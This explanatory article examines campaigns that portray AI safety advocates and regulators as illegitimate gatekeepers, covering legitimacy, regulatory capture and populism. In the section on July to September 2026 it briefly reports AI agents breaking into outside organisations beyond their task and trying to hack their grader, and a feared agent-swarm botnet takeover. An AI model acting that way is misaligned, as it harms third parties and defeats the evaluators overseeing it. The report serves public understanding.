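# Campaigns that portray AI safety experts and regulators as illegitimate gatekeepers

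## Who makes decisions about AI, and what "gatekeeper" means

Since 2023, campaigners have told the public that a small circle of AI safety experts, company executives and officials wants to control what artificial intelligence may become and who may use it. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a September 2026 article in the newsletter The Dossier, accuses safety advocates of wanting to "act as gatekeepers of the AI future". A gatekeeper, in this usage, is a person or body that supposedly decides who may build, release or use an AI system. "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on who currently makes which decisions about AI, and on what authority.

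### Who decides what

The companies that build advanced AI make most of the decisions about it. In the United States, a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, train frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. A developer chooses what to train, which safeguards to add, and when and how to release a model. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, so the owner can turn a customer away or switch off an ability. In a restricted release, the owner gives the model, or some of its abilities, only to selected users.

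The maker of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. The Dossier names Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce among the companies that have warned Congress against blanket restrictions on open-weight frontier models. Several companies in that coalition sell hardware or services on which open models run, so they have a commercial stake in the question.

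Chip makers come earlier in the supply chain. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, picks its customers within limits that the US government sets through export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to tighten those limits.

The people most often called "gatekeepers" have far less formal power. The AI safety field consists of researchers, nonprofits, evaluators and company teams that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and intellectual movement, has funded much of it. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI publish research, draft proposals and lobby. None of them can stop a company from releasing a model, though some of their proposals would give somebody that power.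 According to The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, MIRI's draft international agreement would gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict certain research.

Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research in the United States, are outside bodies that test a developer's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They have generally worked by agreement with the developer, which grants access and decides what to do about the findings. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do similar testing with public money. Neither the third-party evaluators nor the government institutes license models.

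Legislators can bind everyone, and in the United States both Congress and the states are trying to. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes where these efforts stood in late November. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It deals with risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The July text would have barred states from adding new duties in those areas. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws. Connecticut has a broad AI law, which the governor signed although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

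### Objecting to a rule and objecting to its maker

A delegitimising claim is a claim that someone has no right to make a decision, as distinct from a claim that the decision is wrong. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes a delegitimising claim when it argues that the wrong people are making the rules and that safety advocates want to install "a public-private class of permanent gatekeepers". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, instead criticised a rule itself when he objected to a clause in a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

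The difference matters because testing an objection to a rule takes different evidence from testing a claim that the rule-makers are illegitimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that fought the Connecticut law, estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Anyone can check that figure, which Broadband Breakfast notes rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. People who want stronger rules also raise objections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Both arguments can be assessed without knowing who wrote the bill, but testing a claim of illegitimacy requires asking who appointed the rule-makers, who can remove them,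 who pays them and what they stand to gain.

"Legitimacy" can mean the right to make binding decisions (the normative sense) or the public's belief that someone has that right (the sociological sense). A legislature can still have the right after the public stops believing it does, and the public can believe that a popular company has a right it never had. A successful campaign changes what people believe, but its success doesn't show who is entitled to decide.

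Many critics make both objections at once. *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) is a lawyer's reply to a proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Byrne argues that American law generally protects software development as speech, and that joint policies between the two largest AI companies raise a problem under competition law. The validity of those arguments doesn't depend on who the evaluators are, but he also objects to the evaluators themselves, calling them "NGO commissars". Crediting the investor David Sacks, he observes that Anthropic may slow its own research whenever it likes, but that a rule that slows everyone needs the power of the state behind it. This observation is useful well beyond his own case, because a company's authority over its own products doesn't extend to its rivals' products.

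Some supporters of regulation also object to who holds power over AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to leaving it to Anthropic's chief executive, whose company is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), opposes letting company heads write AI policy, but demands strict rules from Congress and protection for open-source models. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the House, argues in The Nation's *AI for the People* that technology billionaires are the ones with illegitimate control.

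One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the critic would accept the same rule if someone else had written it. Fight for the Future would, since its director wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and affected communities. The Dossier's position is harder to classify. Its *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* accepts that powerful systems need testing and monitoring, and even restriction when engineers lack confidence in their controls. It objects largely to who does the testing and what they believe. Elsewhere the author rejects licensing and safety bureaucracies outright, regardless of who runs them.

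Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. People who allege capture attribute a motive to the rule's maker and predict the rule's effect. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls capture the most popular cynical explanation for the AI companies' warnings and argues that this explanation is false.

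### Campaigns and opinions

A campaign is organised, repeated and aimed at the public. Byrne's blog post and Karpf's essay are opinions, and so is a single television interview. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports one such interview, in which Sankar, the technology chief of a company that sells data and AI software to governments, described the belief that AI will end humanity as a "doomsday cult". His employer gives readers a reason to check the claim, but does not make the interview a campaign.

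The Dossier comes closer to a campaign. It ran versions of the gatekeeper argument in June, September, October and late November 2026, the last of which was first published by another outlet, American Greatness. The newsletter repeated the argument publicly, but the articles alone cannot establish whether anyone organised the repetition.

Organised campaigns are easier to identify when they have a budget, and three terms help in tracing their funding. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy group, often called a dark-money group, that does not have to disclose its donors. Astroturfing means presenting paid or organised advocacy as spontaneous public support.

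### The events of July to September 2026

The vocabulary predates the summer's events. In June 2026, The Dossier's *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers* warned of a "small, credentialed priesthood" in charge of access to AI. The following months brought a series of incidents and proposals to which the argument could be applied.

- On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, during a test of hacking ability. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.
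- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.
- In early September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees of AI companies also put their names to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".
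- On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress.
- On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

People disagree about how serious the break-ins were. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the OpenAI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but fears that in six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In its October article, The Dossier blames badly secured test environments for every such incident that outsiders have examined, and denies that software has any desire for freedom.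 Both accounts can be right. A faulty test explains how the agents reached outside systems, while Amodei is worried about what they did once they got there, whether or not they are conscious.

Amodei's essay links to the employees' letter, shares its key phrase and proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian states, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Amodei says that pacing does not mean a halt to training. He also writes that the most effective method is regulation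 covering every US frontier company, including unwilling ones. Here he goes beyond restraint by his own company and proposes to bind its competitors.

Rivals responded warmly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access, and that Musk endorsed the call, though he doubted that research itself would slow. But Trump refused a slowdown, and Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI. Critics in Washington and Beijing both suspected that the essay served to put a few people in control, but they disagreed about which people.

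The accord that followed at the end of the month has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the whole process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". So a president who had rejected the slowdown signed an accord that includes outside evaluation, the part of Amodei's plan that critics had linked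 most directly to gatekeeping, although the companies still choose the evaluator.

### What followed, October to December 2026

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies among those the force will consult.

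The midterm elections in November then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures against data centres, so the figure is weak evidence of how many had frontier safety in mind.

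*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and outlines legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. By then, parts of the safety field had turned against Amodei. In late November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, figures from the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and ControlAI signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety. The Dossier interpreted the dispute as one between two factions that both want central control. The dispute is also evidence against treating the safety field as a single body with a single candidate for gatekeeper.

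The accord now has deadlines but is not legally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It is uncertain whether Congress will add mandatory rules. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a new push from Democrats, with some Republican help, against a president who resists anything that might hinder the industry. In the same article, Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "cannot be trusted" and that Congress therefore has a duty to legislate.

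## How the gatekeeper argument is put together

Senator Warren reasons from distrust of one chief executive to a duty to legislate. The Dossier also reasons from distrust of particular people, but it arrives at a call for fewer restrictions. Two of the newsletter's 2026 essays set out the reasoning at length: *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers*, from June, and *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It.*, from September. Neither numbers its premises, and each supplies steps that the other leaves out. Together they make roughly this argument:

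1. The dispute over AI is about who gets to control and use it, more than about how dangerous it is.
2. The people who warn of catastrophe want themselves and their peers in charge, whether they call for a halt or run AI companies.
3. Their warnings prepare the way for that control, even though most of them believe what they say.
4. When a few people control what everyone else may know or build, the result is stagnation, censorship or tyranny.
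5. Ordinary people will mostly use powerful AI well, and power in too few hands is the greater danger.
6. Engineering, open debate and law can deal with the risks that AI does pose.

Conclusion: Americans should refuse licensing, safety bureaucracies and limits on who may use AI, and should keep the technology open to everyone.

The conclusion depends on premises 4, 5 and 6. If concentrated control turns out badly, wide access turns out well and ordinary means can handle the risks, it hardly matters who the would-be controllers are or what they want. But most of the September essay is about those people, and only one sentence is about premise 6.

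### From risk to access

In the June essay, The Dossier says the question in AI "was never really about capability" and is instead about access. The September essay describes the fight as one over who will control the country's AI future. Both essays replace the question of what AI systems might do with the question of who holds them.

People with very different politics had already pointed out that power is at stake. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes the debate as "also" a contest about control and power. It thus adds the question of power to the question of risk, whereas The Dossier substitutes one for the other. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls the dispute "a fight about power, not progress", and calls for the public to contest how companies and governments use AI. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm*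 (2026), a plan from the Senate campaign of Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, starts from a premise close to The Dossier's, that AI should serve everyone, "not just the few who can profit from it". The plan then proposes guardrails and democratic control. Since premise 1 can lead to more rules or to fewer, it does little to support the conclusion.

The substitution also hides a connection between the two questions. Who should have access to something depends partly on what it can do, which is why pharmacies put aspirin on the shelf but keep morphine behind the counter. The June essay's examples are a child in rural Appalachia, a suburban shopkeeper and an eighteen-year-old who can't afford college, who all gain an AI tutor or strategist. The case for open access is strong for uses like these. The essay, which appeared a month before OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers, does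 not discuss systems that can do this.

The author doesn't avoid the question of risk either. The June essay compares capability concentrated in too few hands with capability spread too widely, and calls the first "history's far more reliable catastrophe." That may be true of governments and armies. But applying it to AI requires comparing the harm a few controllers could do with the harm many users could do, and the essay has set aside the discussion of capability needed for that comparison.

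### Two camps treated as one

The September essay describes two groups of "doomers". The first is an ideological camp, largely effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area, that regards the AI race as an unacceptable risk. The second is corporate, with Anthropic and Dario Amodei as its main example. The Dossier says the two groups reach their views in different ways but agree on the main point, that the right people should be in charge.

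The essay's title denies that doomers want to stop AI, but according to its text, the ideological camp wants a complete halt and would accept control by an approved few only if a halt proved impossible. Accepting that fallback is poor evidence that the camp was only pretending to want a halt. Merging the camps also spreads blame between them. The author adds in a parenthesis that "plenty" of doomers have advocated terrorist-like behaviour, without naming one.

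By late 2026 the two camps disagreed about whether companies like Anthropic should be building frontier models at all. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) replies that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who has long warned of catastrophe, calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "still woefully inadequate".

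Some of the critics even want the more careful companies to stop first. Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. thezvi disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that people who are building something that might kill everyone should stop, and preferably tell everyone else to stop too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited version. One frontier company would announce that it had stopped research into greater capability, defining the pause on its own terms. It would move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. A company that did this would risk its lead, and with it much of its influence over what happens next, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with a shared plan to put such companies in charge.

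The employees' letter that preceded Amodei's first essay also fits premise 2 poorly. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown at that point. Their employers would probably have a large part in designing such tools, so the letter doesn't rule out capture, but the signatories did not demand to make the decisions themselves.

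Premise 2 still has some merit. Salon (2024) asked why people who fear that AI could end humanity had funded, and in some cases founded, the companies racing to build it. It is fair to be suspicious of this overlap in money and people, and the critic who raised it was not arguing for open access. Alexander's position also resembles the fallback The Dossier describes. In thezvi's summary of it, a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen, and much of the remaining hope depends on companies that take alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) seriously.

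CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, comes even closer to the accusation. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would secure the world against dangerous AI. CA23 lists several arguments for this strategy, including the idea that people today "are not that moral", which might motivate Anthropic to gather power. CA23 thinks the strategy is "deeply flawed", and an inference from conduct is weaker evidence than a published plan. But the piece shows that some people whom The Dossier counts as Anthropic's allies worry about the company's power.

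So premise 2 describes a fallback that some safety advocates accept and others reject, not a goal they share. Treating the two camps as one hides the choice between a halt and a managed race, which a reader would most need to understand to judge either camp.

### Motive and truth

Suppose a man who sells fire doors on commission tells a theatre owner that her exits are blocked. She can settle the matter by looking at the exits, so his commission is irrelevant. Now suppose he says that the wiring inside the walls is faulty, and that only his firm may open the walls. She can't check this herself, so she has to decide how far to trust him, and his commission becomes relevant.

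A little probability shows how much a motive can prove. Say that a listener initially gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. She believes that a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. When the warning comes, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 25%:

0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

Then she learns that the company profits from warnings and would issue one 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is therefore no longer evidence either way, and her estimate returns to 10%, not to zero. The numbers are invented, but in general a motive can cancel the value of someone's testimony without giving any reason to believe the opposite. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger was absent.

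Part of what Amodei says about AI is like the blocked exits. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of who gains from talking about it, and outside investigators have described it. Other parts are more like the wiring. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) draws attention to a passage in Amodei's September essay on Anthropic's model cards and risk reports. These documents run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". When a company selects the evidence, readers have good reason to ask what it stands to gain from the selection. They should ask this about reassurances as well as warnings, since a company that is about to sell shares may also profit from appearing to have its models under control.

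Better outside checks would make motives matter less. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei offered outside evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges, company computers, direct contact with employees, and the freedom to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Infobae also notes that the offer lets others verify Anthropic's conduct but does not oblige the company to slow down.

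The September essay, however, counts the companies' "preferred 'third-party' expert associates" among the future gatekeepers. A reader who accepts this has to discount both the warnings, because the companies have an interest in them, and the evaluators, because the companies prefer them. Almost nothing could then count as evidence that a warning was true. The essay's passing complaint that doomers are at war with "auditing shops that disagree with their premises" contains a more useful objection. An evaluator who shares a company's outlook may overlook what a sceptic would notice, which is a reason to have evaluators with different outlooks, including sceptics.

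The September essay concedes that most doomers in the field are "genuinely sincere" and that their bid for control is open, not a secret conspiracy. This is fairer than the charge that the whole alarm is a sales pitch, and it changes what the author needs to prove. If most of the people giving the warnings believe them, greed cannot be the main explanation. They may still be mistaken, or so attached to their own importance that they judge badly, but to show that they are mistaken, a critic has to argue about AI.

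Newport argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent systems, that they may not be possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough to produce them. These are claims about AI, and other researchers can dispute each of them without knowing anything about Newport's interests or those of the people he criticises. If he is right, the extinction warnings become much less convincing. Amodei's fear of a hijacked internet would still apply, because that scenario requires a more capable swarm of agents, not superintelligence.

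The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, a conservative commentary on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, separates the motives of those who raise the alarm from the truth of their claims. It suggests that some of them have "less than benevolent reasons", but still concludes that people should take the concerns seriously. The same distinction applies to The Dossier. Any ties its author has to an advocacy group are a reason to check the essays' factual claims carefully, but they don't affect the strength of the argument against concentrated power.

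### Analogies in place of evidence

Premise 4 is a prediction about what happens when a few people control a technology, and the essays support it almost entirely with comparisons. The longest comes from *Anthem*, Ayn Rand's 1938 novella about a collectivist society that has forgotten electricity. Equality 7-2521, a gifted young man whom the authorities have made a street sweeper, builds a glass box that gives light and takes it to the World Council of Scholars. The scholars want to destroy it because he made it alone and it threatens the Department of Candles.

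The June essay argues that Rand "was not writing fantasy", since the Bolsheviks had seized her father's pharmacy before she left for America. Her experience is evidence about Soviet rule, but the scholars' verdict on the box is not evidence about anything, because Rand wrote them to be wrong. The comparison also assumes that the invention works safely, which is the main question in the argument over frontier AI. By the author's own account, the scholars did not object to any fault in how the box worked. The lone inventor in his tunnel also has little in common with the companies that train frontier models, although he may resemble an independent developer working on an open model.

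The September essay argues that officials "recklessly abused" the word "safety" during the pandemic. It cites no particular rule, but its underlying point about language is sound, because "safety" can mean preventing a specific harm or deciding which opinions an AI model may express. A reader can apply the point to any proposal by asking which harm it is meant to prevent. That harm is clearer in a rule about reporting break-ins by AI agents than in a rule about "harmful" answers.

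The author moves from the pandemic to social media companies' moderation of posts, presented as a warning of what AI safety teams could become. Whatever the truth about moderation, the comparison depends on the same people or aims being behind both. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* is as hostile to doomers as The Dossier is, and accuses them of trying to cripple AI through regulation. Yet it distinguishes the faction that fears extinction from those that worry about misinformation and biased algorithms.

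A second essay from June, The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, uses climate change in the same way. It claims that journalists and liberal politicians predict a catastrophe and demand sweeping government action, and that the catastrophe then fails to arrive on time. An argument from a track record is better than one from a novella, because anyone can look up the record. But it works only against the people who made the failed predictions, and a failed climate forecast is weak evidence about whether a forecast about software is sound.

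The comparison with China is the most serious accusation. The June essay calls central control, mandatory permission and a ranking of who is trustworthy "the CCP model", and argues that some American voices are building a version of it, "intentionally or not". But requiring permission from an authority does not make a system Chinese, since drug approval and pilots' licences require it too. By the essay's own description, the Chinese system is objectionable because of its surveillance and enforced compliance, so the author would need to show that a given safety proposal involves them. Beijing does not recognise the resemblance. In the attack that Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" against China. Since both The Dossier and the Global Times can make this accusation against Amodei, it does not show whose model he is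 following.

Supporters of oversight also choose convenient comparisons. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees, but a critic could list banks that failed under supervision. An analogy can suggest how something might go wrong. But the essays offer only failures, and estimating how often things go wrong when a small group controls a dangerous technology would require a fair sample that includes the cases that went well.

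### Ordinary people against a priesthood

The June essay sets a "credentialed priesthood" against "ordinary people", a kind of argument social scientists call science-related populism. *Science-related populism* (Mede and Schäfer, 2020) adapts the concept of political populism, which pits a virtuous people against a corrupt political elite. In the science-related version, the opponent is an academic elite, and the quarrel is moral as well as practical. Populists accuse this elite of claiming two kinds of authority that rightly belong to the people.

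Decision-making sovereignty is authority over who studies what, when and how, including the power to restrict research in fields that look dangerous. Populists who demand it want ordinary people to set the agenda for science. Truth-speaking sovereignty is authority over what counts as true knowledge. Populists who demand this hold that common sense and everyday experience are better guides to the truth than scientific methods.

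The definition therefore has four parts, and the two essays match some of them much better than others.

| Part of the definition | June essay | September essay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people are virtuous | "faith in ordinary people to do the right thing" | Little, beyond praise for a public that has not accepted "Doomer narratives wholesale" |
| The elite is not | Ideologues who "appointed themselves the stewards" of AI | "ideological fanatics in San Francisco", though most are sincere |
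| The people should decide | Access belongs to "the whole of American society" | "a free and open playing field" |
| The people should say what is true | Almost nothing: the scholars in *Anthem* are wrong about a lamp that works | Objects to experts choosing "which opinions are valid" for a model, and asks for open debate |

Both essays clearly draw a moral contrast between the people and an elite, especially the June essay, and make a version of the first demand, though it concerns the use of products more than the direction of research. The second demand is nearly absent. Neither essay claims that common sense is a better guide to AI than testing. The September essay's defense of dissenting auditors and "intellectual diversity" is a call for rival experts. Mede and Schäfer discuss a similar attitude among people who accept the methods of science but think the research establishment has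 corrupted those methods, and who look for alternative authorities.

The elite in the essays is also only partly academic. It includes company executives, effective altruists and the "Davos class", so ordinary political populism describes much of the hostility just as well. *Is There Such a Thing as Science-Related Populism?* (2021), a short reply to Mede and Schäfer, warns against defining the concept so broadly that it covers things that are not really populist or not really about science, or so narrowly that it leaves out much of today's criticism. The two essays are borderline cases, though the June one fits the concept more closely.

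Mede and Schäfer exclude several kinds of criticism from their definition, including ethical concern about biotechnology and research that corporations commission to cast doubt on findings about smoking or global warming. They observe in a note that industrial campaigns of doubt do not aim to give ordinary people any authority. The sponsors of an argument can therefore use populist language without wanting the public to decide anything. Whether that is true of a given campaign depends on who would hold power if it succeeded.

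Calling an argument populist does not refute it, and neither does pointing to a motive. Sometimes an elite does hold power it should not have, and ordinary people should decide instead. But the essays are vague about what deciding would involve. The June essay gives AI to "the whole of American society", by which it means that everyone with an internet connection can use it. Using a product is different from having a say over it. A shopkeeper with the best available model on her phone has no vote on what the next model will be able to do, or on whether its maker should release it. Abdul for Senate's plan at least proposes public control of those choices, whereas the June essay warns against handing them to bureaucrats or to "some kind of public-private fusion committee".

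### Open access as the remedy

Even when it comes to using AI, removing gatekeepers would not deliver everything the June essay promises, because small businesses may still be unable to afford it. The author calls AI "the fairest and freest playing field in American history" and says the cost of expertise is falling towards zero. But as Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* explains, companies charge for AI by the token, a small unit of text, and agents that work through long tasks use a great many of them. The article cites a Microsoft estimate that 80% of the Fortune 500 already use agents, and predicts that small shops will have to wait, perhaps for a long time, until costs come down.

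Open access also leaves some decisions to a few people. When a company publishes an open-weight model, its managers decide irrevocably, on everyone's behalf, that the model is safe enough to release. If they are wrong, people who never use the model share in the consequences. Open access may still be better, since it prevents any one owner from cutting off users or dictating what they may ask, but its supporters need to defend it as a different distribution of power.

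Most of the argument depends on premise 6. The September essay accepts that AI "undoubtedly has risks", and that some work done in the name of safety addresses genuine concerns. It proposes to meet the risks with engineering, dialogue, open debate, and policy that encourages lawful behaviour. Such policy reopens the question the essay was meant to settle, because somebody has to write it, check who is complying and decide what happens to those who are not.

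The June essay leaves a similar opening. It denies that there is any legitimate ethical or security reason to restrict AI "indefinitely". Read literally, that allows a restriction with an end date, such as a delay of several months while outsiders test a new model's ability to attack computer networks. The author may not have intended this, since the essay opposes "deployment gatekeeping" in general. But someone could accept everything the essay says about priesthoods and concentrated power and still support that delay, provided the rules specified when it would end and who could extend it.

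## The charge that safety warnings serve the companies that issue them

A safety test that delays a new model by several months costs the developer money, and a large company can afford this more easily than a small one. Critics of the AI industry therefore suspect that some companies warn about danger because they want such delays. The idea that a business might welcome costly regulation is older than the AI industry, and its best-known version comes from an economist who worked for the US government.

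### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency and other departments. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

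In Yandle's account, regulators want to avoid mistakes, enforcement costs and angry legislators, so they favour simple rules that apply to everyone. Companies want protection from competition, new technology and losses. They can't easily ask for this in public, but other people may demand a rule that happens to provide it. Yandle's example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because their legal competitors had to close. The regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

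Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act and later help monitor enforcement, while the bootleggers contribute money. He also explained that the details of a rule can reveal the bootleggers' influence. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because he wants less competition and just as many drinkers. Other clues are rules that require a particular technology or treat new plants more strictly than old ones.

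Yandle's best illustration is a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because miners of cleaner western coal had lost their advantage. Yandle also describes the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which employed biologists to search for northern spotted owl habitat on land it didn't own. The company restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while rules to protect the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest. Timber prices rose, and the company's quarterly earnings increased by 81%.

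The model explains why a rule gets enough support to pass and why it takes a certain form. It doesn't cover whether the Baptists are right about the harm, so none of this shows that the owls were safe.

### Andreessen's version

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, he was a little more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, with safety standards drawn up by a broad range of experts and organisations.

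Three weeks after the hearing, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs many AI startups, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He applies Yandle's two roles to AI, though he takes his example from Prohibition in the 1920s. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and protected them from startups and open-source competitors. In a podcast that Fortune (2023) covered the following month, he said big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody can enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers.

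Yandle's scrubber example fits this accusation better than either alcohol story, because it involves an established industry that gained from a rule others had to obey. Bootleggers broke the law and profited when legal sellers had to close, whereas the executives Andreessen has in mind would hold the licences.

Andreessen goes further than Yandle by claiming that the bootleggers win. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Their growth is consistent with capture but doesn't prove it, because they might have grown as much under a weaker law or no law at all, and he offers no comparison that would rule this out.

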